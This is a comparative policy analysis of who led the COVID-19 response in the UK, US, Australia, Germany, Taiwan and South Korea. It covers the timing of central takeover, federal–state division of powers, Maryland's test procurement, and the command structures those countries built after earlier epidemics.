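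She argues that a pandemic involves the duties of many departments, so only No 10 and the Cabinet Office can drive the response. Several witnesses, including Hancock, agreed. HHS had faced the same limit on what one department can do. This is a convincing reason not to leave a pandemic to a health department, but it does not show that No 10 and the Cabinet Office were ready to take over.

### The weeks before the first lockdown

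In the spring of 2020, Johnson may have taken over too late. Hallett thinks he should have been chairing COBR by 18 February at the latest, 13 days before he did, and on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's website she called the response of all four UK governments "too little, too late". Another interpretation is that he took over without the staff, information or committees he needed. Thomas's evidence supports this view more, and he called the working of the Cabinet Office up to May "chaotic". An earlier trigger is the remedy if Johnson was late, but if he was unprepared, it would only have exposed the lack of preparation sooner.

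Thomas also partly defends the timing, because he thinks a prime minister may reasonably let another minister chair COBR before the full scale of an emergency is clear. No 10 said Johnson had been kept in touch throughout.

Johnson had been in the chair for three weeks when he announced the lockdown on 23 March, so the late takeover can't directly explain the last part of the delay, which may have caused the most deaths. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports modelling for England which suggests that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave. DHSC had already lost the lead by that week in mid-March.

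Part of the explanation is the scientific advice, which a prime minister who had taken the chair in February would also have heard. BBC News reported the Inquiry's finding that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the government's scientific advisers did not recommend a change because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading. Professor Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment.

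The centre of government also had poor information. From 24 January ministers received a situation summary with few data fields and little analysis. A basic dashboard of figures from across government replaced it on 16 March, and an interactive version followed on 24 March, the day after the lockdown announcement. Hallett found that the Cabinet Office had lacked the capability to build it sooner.

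The Cabinet Office was in poor shape for other reasons too. Thomas lists the death of Jeremy Heywood, the previous cabinet secretary, who had held the department together, and a reorganisation under Sedwill that had merged some teams and was still at an early stage. Brexit, a change of prime minister and a general election had unsettled it further. Although the Cabinet Office employed several thousand people, the secretariat that supports the cabinet and the prime minister had only "a few hundred", Sedwill said in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *8 November 2023* (2023). Sedwill was also national security adviser as well as cabinet secretary, so he could not pass the management of a crisis to a separate security adviser as some of his predecessors had.

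Thomas explains that when No 10 thinks the Cabinet Office is too slow, the prime minister's own staff start making the decisions, and confidence in the Cabinet Office falls further. MacNamara described something similar happening in March 2020, recalling concern about "an over-mighty No 10 operating without Ministers" and about several groups of people having much the same conversation. Hallett credits Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, with helping to change the government's strategy in mid-March. The centre therefore corrected its course more because of one adviser's judgement than because of any working system.

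The government already had a better design for its committees. Ministers had used it in late 2019 to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, but officials did not return to it until June 2020, when they created Covid-S and Covid-O.

Johnson's illness exposed another gap, in the plans for replacing him. Raab described them as "pretty sparse", and he had no guidance on how to do the job. MacNamara said there was "an unavoidable element of making it up as we went along". Hallett attributes it to luck that decisions continued, because Johnson had already announced the lockdown when he fell ill. If he had fallen ill a fortnight earlier, it would not have been clear who would decide.

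If Johnson had taken over on 18 February, the main gain would probably have been time to prepare, rather than an earlier lockdown. Other departments could have started planning for school closures and for people who needed protection at home, and officials could have built the dashboard and an advisory team before ministers needed them. That would have depended on someone at the centre of government knowing what to build. The lack of preparation lasted about three months, so on the evidence from March to May it did more damage than the 13-day delay.

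### Autumn 2020

By September the government had the two committees and the Taskforce, and the prime minister was clearly in charge. The autumn still did not go much better than the spring, which suggests that the lack of these bodies had not been the only problem.

Decision-making went badly that autumn. In mid-September, as infections rose, advisers recommended new restrictions and ministers considered a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. On the morning of 18 September, Simon Case, who had just succeeded Sedwill as cabinet secretary, told Hancock that the idea was "gaining traction" with Johnson. By the end of the day, Johnson wanted to keep the existing local restrictions and enforce them harder. On 25 October, Vallance noted that Johnson was arguing for "letting it all rip". On 31 October, Johnson announced a second lockdown in England, six weeks after the first advice to act. Hallett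 found that the delay had allowed infections and deaths to rise.

Hallett attributes much of this to Johnson's habit of changing his mind. Case had complained in August that the prime minister "changes strategic direction every day". Johnson told the Inquiry that he did not recognise the words in Vallance's note, and that when he spoke bluntly he did so to represent the layman and encourage others to speak freely. Hallett accepts that the choices in March were agonising. By the autumn, however, Johnson knew far more about the virus and had already seen the value of acting early.

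The new structures were still immature in autumn 2020, so that period is not quite a fair test of them. DHSC was pressing for restrictions and the Treasury for an open economy, and nobody had properly combined the two cases. Johnson often faced what looked like a straight choice between health and the economy, although limiting the virus early might have spared the economy a longer lockdown. In November, Case was still asking for estimates of how the second lockdown would affect society and non-COVID health. The Taskforce began weighing health, economic and social effects together in its packs only in about January 2021.

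The government also hadn't stated a level of infections that would force a decision. After the first lockdown, it aimed to keep the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) below 1. Professor Angela McLean, who co-chaired the government's modelling group, called this "only half a strategy" without a view on how many infections were tolerable. Hallett considers the first adequate framework to be the spring 2021 plan, which set four tests for lifting restrictions.

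Johnson was prime minister in both periods, so nobody can neatly separate his influence from that of the structures, but a fully working Taskforce could probably have given him better options in September and still not have made him choose one sooner. Sedwill had tried to use formal meetings to force decisions and make the government stick to them. He conceded that this did not change how Johnson behaved with his inner circle, and in May Johnson told Sedwill he had lost confidence in him.

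A drawback of moving the lead to the head of government is that officials have nobody higher to turn to when the prime minister hesitates, whereas they can take a struggling department's problems to him. An Institute for Government report author told Mace Magazine in March 2021 that little can be done about a prime minister who won't decide, "short of all the cabinet resigning".

### When the centre should take over

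The pre-pandemic rule that the prime minister leads in a "catastrophic" emergency did not specify when the prime minister should take over. Thomas knew of no detailed guidance on when the prime minister should start chairing COBR, and a slow-growing emergency can become catastrophic without anyone declaring it.

Thomas suggests three occasions for stepping in: when the response needs the whole of government, when the public or officials need a signal that the prime minister is in charge, and when the responsible department has lost control of the response. Whether a signal is needed is a political judgement that a plan can do little to define. Loss of control is a good reason to act but a poor trigger if the centre relies on the department to report it, as No 10 did with DHSC. To use this trigger, the Cabinet Office needs people who can check the department's staffing, supplies and forecasts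 for themselves.

The need for a whole-of-government response is the easiest condition to write down in advance, because planners can judge it from what the emergency may require. A plan could say that the prime minister takes the chair once the lead department's reasonable worst-case scenario calls for major action by, say, three other departments. COVID-19 would have met that test in February 2020, long before anyone knew how many people had the virus, because it could lead to school closures, travel restrictions and people being unable to work.

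Such a rule would sometimes bring in the prime minister for an outbreak that health officials go on to contain, a case where Hallett sees no need for a wider response across government. This is manageable if the prime minister can take the chair without automatically setting up every other structure. The prime minister could chair a few COBR meetings, ask what each department would need, and hand the chair back if the danger passed.

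The move from COBR to longer-term committees needs its own trigger. Hallett found that the UK still had no plan for recognising when a short emergency has become a long one. In 2020 almost twelve weeks passed between Sedwill's advice to set up the implementation groups and the first meeting of Covid-S. A plan could instead set a time limit. For example, the standing committees and their taskforce could start work after four weeks of COBR meetings unless ministers decide that the emergency is nearly over. Officials would have to choose the taskforce's senior staff and arrange its data beforehand, as Hallett recommends.

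### What the department should keep

Thomas argues that a clearly designated department should remain the main source of advice even when the prime minister leads. The centre could not have replaced DHSC in 2020, because DHSC oversaw the National Health Service in England and Public Health England, and the Cabinet Office had no comparable expertise or field staff. The health secretary also kept his legal powers, so Johnson could announce a lockdown but Hancock made the regulations that enforced it. A plan that transfers the lead to the head of government's office therefore has to keep the minister who holds the legal powers involved in decisions.

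The department should give up the chair of any committee that examines its own performance. Covid-O improved on the implementation groups partly because its usual chair, Gove, did not run a department with a large share of the response. The same applies to the Treasury, since Sunak had chaired the group on the economic response. The department should also stop balancing its own concerns against everyone else's, and instead pass its evidence to a central team that has to set out all the effects of a decision together.

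The plan also has to say who can act for the prime minister, because a department that has just lost the lead needs to know whose instructions to follow. Hallett found that Cummings tried to make decisions that were Johnson's to make and commissioned work without Johnson's express authority, an arrangement Johnson was content with. MacNamara said that when Cummings asked her to do something, it was unclear whether the request came from the prime minister. Johnson defended "a disputatious culture in Number 10" as better than a quiet one and denied that it had affected decisions, but Hallett concluded that the hostility had made them worse. The plan could require the cabinet secretary's office to issue decisions in writing and name the minister who takes over if the prime minister falls ill.

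## Dividing the lead between national and regional governments

Trump and Johnson changed who led the response within their national governments, but they could not reassign powers that belonged to lower levels of government. In the United States, those included the main powers for slowing an epidemic. In the spring of 2020, state governors closed businesses, told people to stay at home and began agreeing with neighbouring states on how to reopen. They also tried to buy masks, ventilators and tests on the world market. People often said that the governors were filling a vacuum left by Washington, which is a fair description of their search for supplies but a poor one of the closures, because the power to order those already belonged to the states.

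### Closing and reopening the states

Puerto Rico issued the first stay-at-home order on 15 March and California the first by a state on 19 March, according to Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues in *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders* (2020). By 30 March at least 23 states had acted or were about to, according to the National Governors Association's *Memorandum on Scope of Federal Authority to Alter State Responses to COVID-19* (2020). By the end of May, 42 states and territories, including Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia, had ordered at least some residents to stay at home. Eight more only advised it, and six, including Arkansas, Nebraska and Wyoming, issued no order at all.

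Many governors acted during the two weeks when FEMA was taking over federal operations, and they did not need to know which agency was in charge. The federal contribution was a set of advisory distancing guidelines, which the White House extended on 29 March to the end of April.

Reopening raised the question of who decided. On 13 April 2020 the governors of California, Oregon and Washington announced a pact, and seven north-eastern states formed a council. Seven midwestern states followed on 16 April, according to Ballotpedia's *Multistate agreements to reopen after the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic, 2020*. These were agreements to consult. The western governors promised shared principles and common measures, but each state was still "building a state-specific plan", according to the California Governor's Office's *California, Oregon & Washington Announce Western States Pact* (2020). The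 north-eastern states went a little further, with each governor sending a health official, an economic official and a chief of staff to the council.

A reporter asked Trump that same day whether the pacts undermined him. He replied that the states "can't do anything without the approval of the President" and later said that "the authority is total", according to the briefing transcript kept by The American Presidency Project. Asked which part of the Constitution gave him this authority, he answered "numerous provisions" and offered a legal brief. Governors of both parties objected, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump claims he has 'total' authority over reopening economy* (2020). Trump backed down a day later and said he would not pressure any governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington*. On 16 April he issued guidelines for reopening in three phases and told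 the governors to "call your own shots", as quoted in Mulvihill's *Lacking U.S. coordination, states team up* (2020).

The law mostly favored the governors. A president's power has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. In a legal note of May 2020, the Congressional Research Service found no statute that let the president cancel state orders. Congress had given him several narrower health and emergency powers and had expressly preserved the states' own, which suggests it did not want him to have that power. The service also found no sufficient basis in the powers the Constitution gives the president directly, and no tradition of presidents overriding state health rules.

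Washington did have some narrower tools:

- The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering private industry in an emergency, to keep a critical industry open despite a state closure.
- Congress could attach conditions to federal money, if they were clear, related to the purpose of the money and not coercive. The Supreme Court has allowed a threat to 5% of a state's highway funds and struck down one to more than 10% of its whole budget.
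- Congress could probably give businesses a right to reopen, since business affects interstate commerce. It could not order governors to lift their own orders.

The rule behind that last limit stops the federal government from making states adopt or enforce its policies, so it also applies to closures. Trump said on 13 April that he could have closed the states himself. He could have restricted some travel under federal quarantine law, but he could not have made an unwilling governor issue a stay-at-home order.

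### Fifty buyers and FEMA

Trump told governors on 16 March to try to get respirators and ventilators themselves. Three days later he said the federal government was "not a shipping clerk" (Sherman, 2020, *Are states in a bidding war over medical gear with the feds?*). Charlie Baker, the Republican governor of Massachusetts, told Trump the same day that he had followed this advice and lost three big orders to federal buyers. Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, compared buying equipment to bidding on eBay against the other states, and said FEMA then joined in and pushed up the price.

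How much this raised prices is hard to say. Sherman asked officials for written evidence that the federal government had outbid them and found none. Two pieces of evidence do not depend on governors' accounts. On 24 March the trade association for makers of ventilators and other devices asked FEMA to name a lead agency for allocation, because its members could not judge which customers needed the goods most. And William Touhey Jr., a fire chief near Boston, lost an overseas order of 30,000 gowns less because his town was outbid than because FEMA was put ahead of it. The distributor told him it had redirected the gowns to FEMA, according to High Plains Public Radio's *A War for Medical Supplies* (2020).

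FEMA could run that queue using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own contracts first and allocate scarce goods. FEMA was designated to coordinate the act's use, but the division responsible had four full-time staff before the pandemic, according to Lee and colleagues. FEMA raised this to 30 by borrowing people from other agencies, many of whom needed training. FEMA, for its part, complained that state and local officials overestimated what they needed. They probably did, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have reason to inflate it.

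On 3 May Cuomo announced that New York and six neighbours would buy protective equipment together (Axios, *Cuomo announces 7-state consortium for buying PPE*, 2020). The governors presented this as a way to stop competing with one another (Connecticut Governor's Office, *Governor Lamont Announces Multi-State Agreement to Develop Regional Supply Chain for PPE*, 2020). Trump had told them to do their own buying almost seven weeks earlier.

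### Maryland's tests from South Korea

Governor Larry Hogan of Maryland, another Republican, bought half a million tests from a South Korean company, LabGenomics. State auditors later reconstructed the purchase, mostly from interviews because the agencies had kept few records. The dates and prices below come from the Maryland Office of Legislative Audits' *Review of Procurement of Certain COVID Tests* (2021).

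| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | LabGenomics applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for emergency authorisation |
| 30 March | The FDA asked it to change a control material in the test |
| 2 April | Maryland ordered 500,000 tests for $9 million, with full payment in advance |
| 3 April | LabGenomics resubmitted its application with the new material |
| 18 and 22 April | The tests arrived on two chartered flights, which cost $464,369 |
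| 29 April | The FDA authorised the new version, which Maryland's tests did not match |
| 21 May and 17 June | LabGenomics delivered 500,000 replacements for a further $2.5 million, plus $14,265 for shipping |
| 23 June | Maryland sent back almost all of the first batch |

Maryland had expected to pay $18 a test but paid about $24, including the replacements and flights. The first tests that matched the authorisation arrived seven weeks after the order. Two laboratories had checked the original batch. One had no concerns about reliability, but the other thought the tests were likely to give more false negatives and inconclusive results. The original tests also took six to eight hours to process, compared with three to four for a rival product. The health department said it replaced the original tests because a better version had become available.

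The FDA had asked for the change three days before Maryland placed its order. State officials had checked that the company had applied for authorisation, but they never required it to supply the version the FDA approved. The state had only a letter of intent with the company, and no contract that could have included that requirement.

The auditors also could not find out who had decided to buy the tests. The head of the purchasing department referred them to the health department, where the former and acting secretaries both said they had not been involved. An official there pointed to the governor's office, whose former chief of staff did not know either.

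Hogan called the audit "complete nonsense" and said the state had used all the tests, according to MyMCMedia's *‘Complete Nonsense’*. That was roughly true of the replacement tests. A follow-up, *Review of Certain Emergency Procurements* (Hook, Adler and colleagues, 2022), found that laboratories had used 460,596 of them, or 92%, on patient samples. The state's laboratory had also found that they detected the virus consistently. So Maryland got a large supply of working tests, though later and at a higher price than planned.

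Other Maryland purchases also had weak paperwork. The state's agencies made 848 emergency purchases worth $1.7 billion between March 2020 and May 2021, and 11 of the 15 that auditors examined broke procurement rules. In one, the state ordered 1.55 million masks and 110 ventilators from a firm called Blue Flame Medical for $12.5 million and paid half in advance. Nothing arrived on time, and the state eventually settled for the masks and 37 ventilators. Other states had to vet unfamiliar suppliers in the same weeks, each largely on its own.

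### Was there a vacuum?

Under federal doctrine, local officials carry out disaster response, states manage it, and the federal government supports them, generally on request, when the job exceeds what they can do. The governors' actions fall into two groups under this rule, with their actions on travel somewhere between the two.

| What governors did | Whose job it was | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered people to stay at home and closed businesses | The states' | They hold the general power to protect health |
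| Decided when to reopen, alone or in pacts | The states' | The same power; Washington could advise |
| Set up testing sites | The states', with federal help | The White House guidelines of April 2020 said so too |
| Restricted travellers from other states | Shared | Both levels have quarantine powers, and a state's order stands unless it conflicts with a federal one |
| Competed abroad for masks and ventilators | Largely federal, once every state was short | The shortage exceeded what any state could solve |
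| Judged whether an unauthorised foreign test was good enough to buy | Largely federal | The FDA authorises tests and knew what was wrong with this one |

The first three rows show ordinary state government on a very large scale. No federal body could have issued the orders, so the governors were not standing in for one. But they lacked a reliable source of federal advice while the White House was changing its own arrangements.

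When every state is short of supplies at once, the federal government has to step in. Having states buy for themselves first, with Washington as backup, works for a hurricane, when one state can borrow from the other 49. Juliette Kayyem, a former homeland security official quoted by Sherman, called the pandemic the first 50-state disaster and warned that no state would lend what it might soon need. Trump nearly reversed the federal and state roles that spring. He claimed the final say over reopening, which belonged to the governors, and for some weeks treated a national shortage as theirs to solve.

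### Whether variation between states did harm

Stay-at-home orders in one state affected people in others. Moreland and colleagues analysed mobile phone location data from counties under compulsory orders and found that movement fell in 97.6% of them. Movement also fell in places without an order after California issued the first one, and rose in places still under orders after Alaska became the first state to lift its own. News of the pandemic was also changing behaviour everywhere in those weeks, so the orders can't explain all of these changes.

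Zhao, Holtz and Aral (2021) estimated in *Interdependent program evaluation* that a state's own closure reduced its residents' mobility by 3 to 4%, while closures in all the other states reduced it by a further 8 to 14%. A state's own reopening increased mobility by 2 to 3%, and reopening in all the other states increased it by 12 to 21%. On these figures, a governor had less influence over residents' movements than the other governors combined. People also got around the rules by travelling from closed places to open ones, and such travel rose by 12 to 29%.

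Mobility is only a rough guide to infection. *Quantifying the spatial spillover effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on pandemic risk* (2023) also estimates cases, and attributes about 61% of confirmed US cases up to early August 2020 to effects that crossed state lines. That estimate depends heavily on the model and has a wide range, from 53% to 84%. In the same model, tighter rules in just a few states with a lot of internal movement would have reduced cases across the whole country, a result that may be more useful to a planner.

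The studies support agreeing on timing, especially for reopening, but not identical rules. In March, when New York was among the places hit hardest, a closure designed for New York would have burdened Wyoming heavily for little benefit. The regional pacts were a sensible but weak attempt to agree on timing.

### Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom

Australia already had a division of powers and a pandemic plan. The federal government controlled the external border and quarantine, the states ran hospitals, schools and police, and a standing committee of chief health officers advised them all. But the country improvised the forum where its leaders agreed on policy. On 13 March 2020 the prime minister, Scott Morrison, and the eight state and territory leaders agreed to form a National Cabinet, which first met two days later. It had no legal power over its members, so each government decided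 whether to put the agreed policies into effect under its own laws.

The National Cabinet acted quickly. On 27 March it decided to put returning travellers into hotel quarantine, and the scheme began the following night. But governments disagreed about internal borders. Several states closed theirs, Morrison objected to some of the closures, and the High Court upheld Western Australia's. Responsibility for hotel quarantine was also split, because quarantine was a federal power but the states ran the scheme. In Victoria the virus escaped from the hotels and set off a second wave in which more than 700 people died. A judge-led inquiry could not establish who had decided to use private security guards. Maryland's auditors had a similar problem.

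In Germany, the 16 states carried out an existing federal law on infectious disease. Chancellor Angela Merkel and the state premiers agreed on common rules through their existing conference, which had no power to bind anyone. In May 2020 they agreed that a district with more than 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week had to tighten its restrictions. But each state still decided how to apply these agreements, and by the following spring several were not applying a similar trigger they had all accepted. In March 2021 the conference agreed overnight on an Easter shutdown, and Merkel withdrew it a day later with an apology. In April the federal parliament passed an "emergency brake", which automatically imposed curfews and closures in any district with more than 100 weekly cases per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The move from agreements to law took a year, and it was possible only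 because Germany's constitution lets the federal parliament legislate on infectious disease.

The United Kingdom's four governments published a joint plan on 3 March 2020, met in COBR and locked down on the same evening. Health was already devolved, so each could lift its restrictions separately, but they had not agreed how to consult each other once COBR stopped meeting. On 10 May Johnson replaced "stay at home" with "stay alert", but the change applied only to England, and the other three governments kept the old message. COBR did not meet again until late September. Johnson later told the Inquiry that regular meetings with the first ministers would have made the UK look like a federation.

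Money limited the devolved governments more than law did, because they could close businesses but couldn't pay the workers. When Wales planned a two-week lockdown for October 2020, its first minister asked the Treasury to bring forward a new wage support scheme, and the Treasury refused. A week into the Welsh lockdown, Johnson announced one for England and extended the more generous furlough scheme across the UK.

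The UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that the four governments will diverge in a long emergency. It recommends that the UK government invite the devolved governments to COBR as standard practice, and that a forum of all four heads of government start work when decisions pass from COBR to the separate nations. All four governments replied to the recommendations in March 2026. The forum would have helped in May 2020, when the main failure was a lack of warning. It would have helped less with the Welsh request, because the Treasury could still have refused it.

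### What to keep national

The national lead should buy and distribute goods that every region is short of, using a published allocation rule. The rule matters because central control alone does not ensure that supplies go where they are needed. In the United States, the federal stockpile divided masks by population, not by where the patients were. Central buying can also be done badly. Germany's health ministry bought billions of masks in 2020, far more than the country used, and spent years in court with suppliers. Regions can keep buying for themselves if they register large orders with the national buyer, which should have to notify them in writing before it takes over an order.

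Technical approval should also be national, and the regulator should have a telephone number that state purchasing officers can call. An officer about to wire $9 million abroad should be able to ask that day whether the product is likely to pass.

National governments control external borders almost everywhere. Control of travel between regions is harder to assign, because regional governments with few cases will want to keep out travellers from other regions, and courts may let them. A plan can at least specify who may close an internal border, for how long, and which lorries and workers may still cross. It should also name one body to run quarantine for arrivals from abroad, including quarantine hotels.

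If a region meets an agreed threshold and closes its businesses, the national treasury should pay income support on the same terms as it would for a national closure. The threshold requires every region to count cases in the same way, so the data have to be national too. Governments will have a similar need for national data on AI incidents. California already has developers report serious safety incidents to its own emergency office.

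Regions can keep responsibility for closures, reopening, testing sites, hospital capacity and enforcement, since they have the staff and usually the legal authority. The plan should ask each region to give its neighbours notice, perhaps two days for a closure and a week for a reopening, because reopening is less urgent and seems to affect them at least as much.

Plans also have to allow for a national lead that declines the work, as the White House did with supplies in March 2020. Regions can prepare by signing a joint purchasing agreement that includes a contract template and names an official to approve each order. With such an agreement in place, the seven north-eastern states could have started buying together in mid-March.

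## Giving the lead its powers and staff in advance: Taiwan and South Korea

Before 2020, governments could have closed most of the gaps in the American and British plans. Taiwan and South Korea had closed some of them because each had handled an earlier coronavirus badly. Taiwan rewrote its epidemic law after SARS in 2003, and South Korea rebuilt its disease agency after MERS in 2015. Both governments used their planned structures against COVID-19, and both had few deaths in the first year. The structures may explain some of that success, though it is hard to say how much.

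### Taiwan's command center

Taiwan had to work out who would lead its SARS response during the 2003 outbreak. The health department opened a SARS center on 17 March and invited other ministries to meetings. The epidemic grew too large for that arrangement, and on 28 April the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, formed its own committee to run the response. *我國生物病原災害應變體系之探討* (蕭, 林 and colleagues, 2016), a study by officials at Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (Taiwan CDC), concludes that the slow start weakened control of the disease and reduced public confidence in the government.

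The legislature responded in 2004 with a new version of the epidemic law, which it revised again in 2007. In the English text from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, Article 17 of the *Communicable Disease Control Act* lets the ministry set up a Central Epidemic Command Center with the Executive Yuan's approval. A single commander may then "unify command, supervise and coordinate" government bodies at every level, along with state enterprises and civic groups. The commander can only arrange for support from the armed forces, not command them.

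The Act mostly leaves legal powers with the bodies that already hold them, but has those bodies act on the commander's instructions. While the center exists:

- Local governments must follow the commander's instructions when they close schools, limit gatherings or restrict traffic.
- Government bodies may requisition private land, buildings, vehicles, medicines and equipment, with compensation.
- They may take over hospitals and public places for isolation and call up staff to run them.
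- They may ration supplies and have firms sell them at fixed prices, free of business tax and of some competition rules.

Article 6 also lists what each ministry must do in an epidemic. The economics ministry handles the supply of protective equipment, the interior ministry controls entry and exit, and the education ministry watches for disease in schools. American health officials had no such list when they found they could not coordinate the Department of Education.

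Taiwan CDC's *中央流行疫情指揮中心實施辦法* (2004, revised 2008), a short regulation, sets the staffing rules. Ministries must draw up a duty roster and an emergency contact list, and send people to the center by the time the commander sets. They must also keep written records of instructions and phone calls that involve responsibility for a decision. Such a rule might have helped the investigators in Maryland and Victoria who could not find out who had made a decision.

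The Act does not say who the commander should be, so the cabinet can choose someone suited to the threat. For the 2009 influenza pandemic, it put the vice premier in overall charge, with the health minister as commander under him, and 26 ministries and agencies took part. For the 2013 outbreak of H7N9 bird flu in China, it chose the head of the disease agency. By 2020, officials had already run the center in both a large emergency and a small one. But 蕭 and colleagues warned that the system depended on experienced staff and could run short of them without regular training.

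### South Korea's headquarters

MERS infected 186 people in South Korea in 2015 and killed 38, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. A committee of the National Assembly held nine hearings on what had gone wrong. The reforms that followed gave the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) more authority and a 24-hour operations center staffed by full-time epidemiologists, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*. KCDC opened a temporary center in 2016 and completed the permanent one in January 2019, a year before the COVID-19 outbreak, according to its report *The current COVID-19 situation and response measures in Republic of Korea* (2020).

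The legislature also provided for trained outbreak investigators, 30 in the health ministry and two in each of the larger local governments. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) lists this among many legal changes after MERS, including a duty to publish patients' movements and a right to paid leave in quarantine. The review is thorough but not independent, because its expert panel had taken part in making the laws.

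The two main parts of the response structure are KCDC's disease control headquarters, which investigates cases and traces contacts, and a wider headquarters, which coordinates the whole government if the disaster is large enough. Between them, the health ministry sets up its own headquarters to support KCDC's work. More of this structure comes into use as the alert rises through four levels (blue, yellow, orange and red).

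The general disaster law, in a translation from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2021), gives the ministry in charge some leverage over its equals. It may ask other agencies for staff, money or administrative action, and they have to comply unless they have a compelling reason not to. By default the interior minister heads the wider headquarters. The prime minister may take over on either of two grounds:

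1. The prime minister judges that the disaster needs an integrated response from the whole government.
2. The interior minister recommends it, either independently or because the ministry running the response has asked.

The first route would have suited Britain, where the health department did not ask for help early in 2020, and the second would have suited the US health department, which did ask.

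The National Assembly added this rule in December 2014, after the ferry Sewol sank that April. MERS reached South Korea in May 2015, but no prime minister used the rule until 2020. So having a good handover clause did not prevent South Korea's worst failure against an epidemic.

### The first weeks of 2020

| Date in 2020 | Step | Who led after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Taiwan opens its command center at level 3, the lowest | Chou Jih-haw, director-general of Taiwan CDC |
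| 20 January | South Korea confirms its first case and goes from blue to yellow | KCDC, through its disease control headquarters |
| 23 January | Taiwan raises the center to level 2 | Chen Shih-chung, the health minister |
| 27 January | South Korea goes to orange | KCDC, supported by a health ministry headquarters under the minister, Park Neung-hoo |
| 23 February | South Korea goes to red | Prime Minister Chung Sye-kyun, with Park as first deputy |
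| 27 February | Taiwan raises the center to level 1, the highest | Chen, whom the premier reappointed |

Taiwan opened the center the day before it confirmed its first case. Chen took over from the disease agency's head three days later, and both men belonged to the same ministry. *Central Epidemic Command Center* (2020), by Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, gives the dates of the upgrades.

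Premier Su Tseng-chang accepted Chen's suggestion to upgrade the center to level 1 and kept him as commander, the Taipei Times (2020) reported. The cabinet could have put someone more senior in charge at that level, as it had in 2009, and Taiwan's government had previously described the center as headed by "the Premier or a designated equivalent." Unlike Alex Azar in Washington, Chen could formally command his cabinet peers, because the law created the role and the premier had appointed him to it.

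Mask rationing shows how the command center used other ministries. From 6 February, people bought a fixed ration with their health insurance cards. The scheme relied on the economics ministry for production, the insurer for its records and pharmacies for sales. Officials could requisition masks and fix the price under powers dating from the post-SARS reforms. The center also quarantined people returning from Wuhan for 14 days and ordered home quarantine for travellers from the city of Wenzhou, according to Taiwan CDC's *Press Releases* (2020). By 12 March, Taiwan had tested 15,413 people and found 49 cases, with one death, according to *CECC response measures for addressing COVID-19 outbreak in Taiwan* (Chen, 2020).

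The standing law did not cover everything. The center's running costs came out of the health ministry's budget, so the legislature passed a temporary special act in February 2020 and then a special budget. Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare received about NT$17 billion, including NT$4.6 billion for border quarantine, hospital preparation and isolation, according to its report *嚴重特殊傳染性肺炎防治及紓困振興特別條例施行執行情形專題報告* (2020). In *因應 COVID-19 疫情之法制建構及修法展望*, 張 and 蔡 write that the special act also added incentives, heavier penalties and rules on using personal data, and they discuss how the permanent law should change as a result.

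On the day of South Korea's first case, Chung told the health minister and KCDC's director that they "must strictly follow the established manual", Asia Economy reported. A large outbreak at a church in Daegu then took the country to 602 cases by 23 February. Chung became the first prime minister to head the wider headquarters, according to the same outlet. Park ran disease control as first deputy, and the interior minister, Jin Young, organised support between central and local government as second deputy. Park told reporters that the alert level had changed but the system for controlling the disease would not.

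Even this arrangement was partly improvised. The law had named only the interior minister as deputy for a domestic disaster of this kind. The National Assembly did not add a clause allowing a joint deputy until June 2020, four months after Park had started doing the job.

### How far the leads held

Political leaders in Taiwan and South Korea were involved throughout, which qualifies the common claim that the planned leads there held. When Chung took charge in South Korea, the lead passed to the head of government's office, eight days before Boris Johnson made the equivalent move in London. President Moon Jae-in had led a meeting with ministers and all 17 regional leaders as early as 30 January, according to Dailypharm, and Chung was chairing expanded meetings a week before he formally took charge. In Taiwan, the vice premier attended the command center on its first day. But political leaders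 in both countries joined structures that already existed, and the health officials below them mostly kept their jobs.

KCDC was also less dominant than its reputation suggests. Cho, Kang and Lee (2022), in *Korea's Response to COVID-19 According to Set Time Frames*, used 11,832 official documents to map which bodies met, supported or cooperated with one another. KCDC had the most connections until 18 February, but the foreign ministry then overtook it in the weeks when cases rose fastest. The study counts contacts rather than decisions, and the 63 participants it covers include foreign countries, so it probably overstates the foreign ministry's role. It still shows how quickly the work spread beyond the health agencies.

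In the June 2020 column *The 'KDCA' Remains Only Half Upgraded*, Choi argued that KCDC's real authority covered only investigation and quarantine. The health ministry controlled medical resources, the justice and foreign ministries handled immigration, and contact with local health centers went through the interior ministry. The government was then planning to make KCDC independent of the health ministry, but also to move KCDC's research institute to the ministry, which would have cut the agency's staff from 907 to 746.

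The government dropped the transfer. When the agency became the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (KDCA) in September 2020, it kept the institute and gained 384 staff and five regional centers, according to KDCA's *Opening of Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency* (2020). The change made the agency more independent but did not give it the lead over the whole government. The reform plan left work between ministries with the health ministry, and Asia Economy reported that KDCA and the ministry would still respond together in a nationwide crisis.

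Taiwan's system faced a harder test in May 2021. Weeks after the command center shortened quarantine for pilots, the virus spread from airline crews and a quarantine hotel, and separately through Taipei's Wanhua district. Taiwan had recorded 12 deaths before May and had about 850 by the end of the year. Around 1% of the population had received a vaccine when the outbreak began. Japan and the United States donated doses, and in June President Tsai Ing-wen authorised the chip maker TSMC and a foundation set up by Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, to negotiate for the BioNTech vaccine after the government's talks had failed. Chen remained commander and was still announcing decisions on restrictions in September, as Focus Taiwan's *Vaccine rollout just one factor in looking at lowering of COVID alert* (2021) reported.

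The commander's powers had worked well for masks because Taiwan could requisition domestic factories, but they were no use with a foreign vaccine manufacturer that had too few doses for its customers. The president and private donors therefore took the lead in practice on part of the vaccine supply, although nobody replaced the commander.

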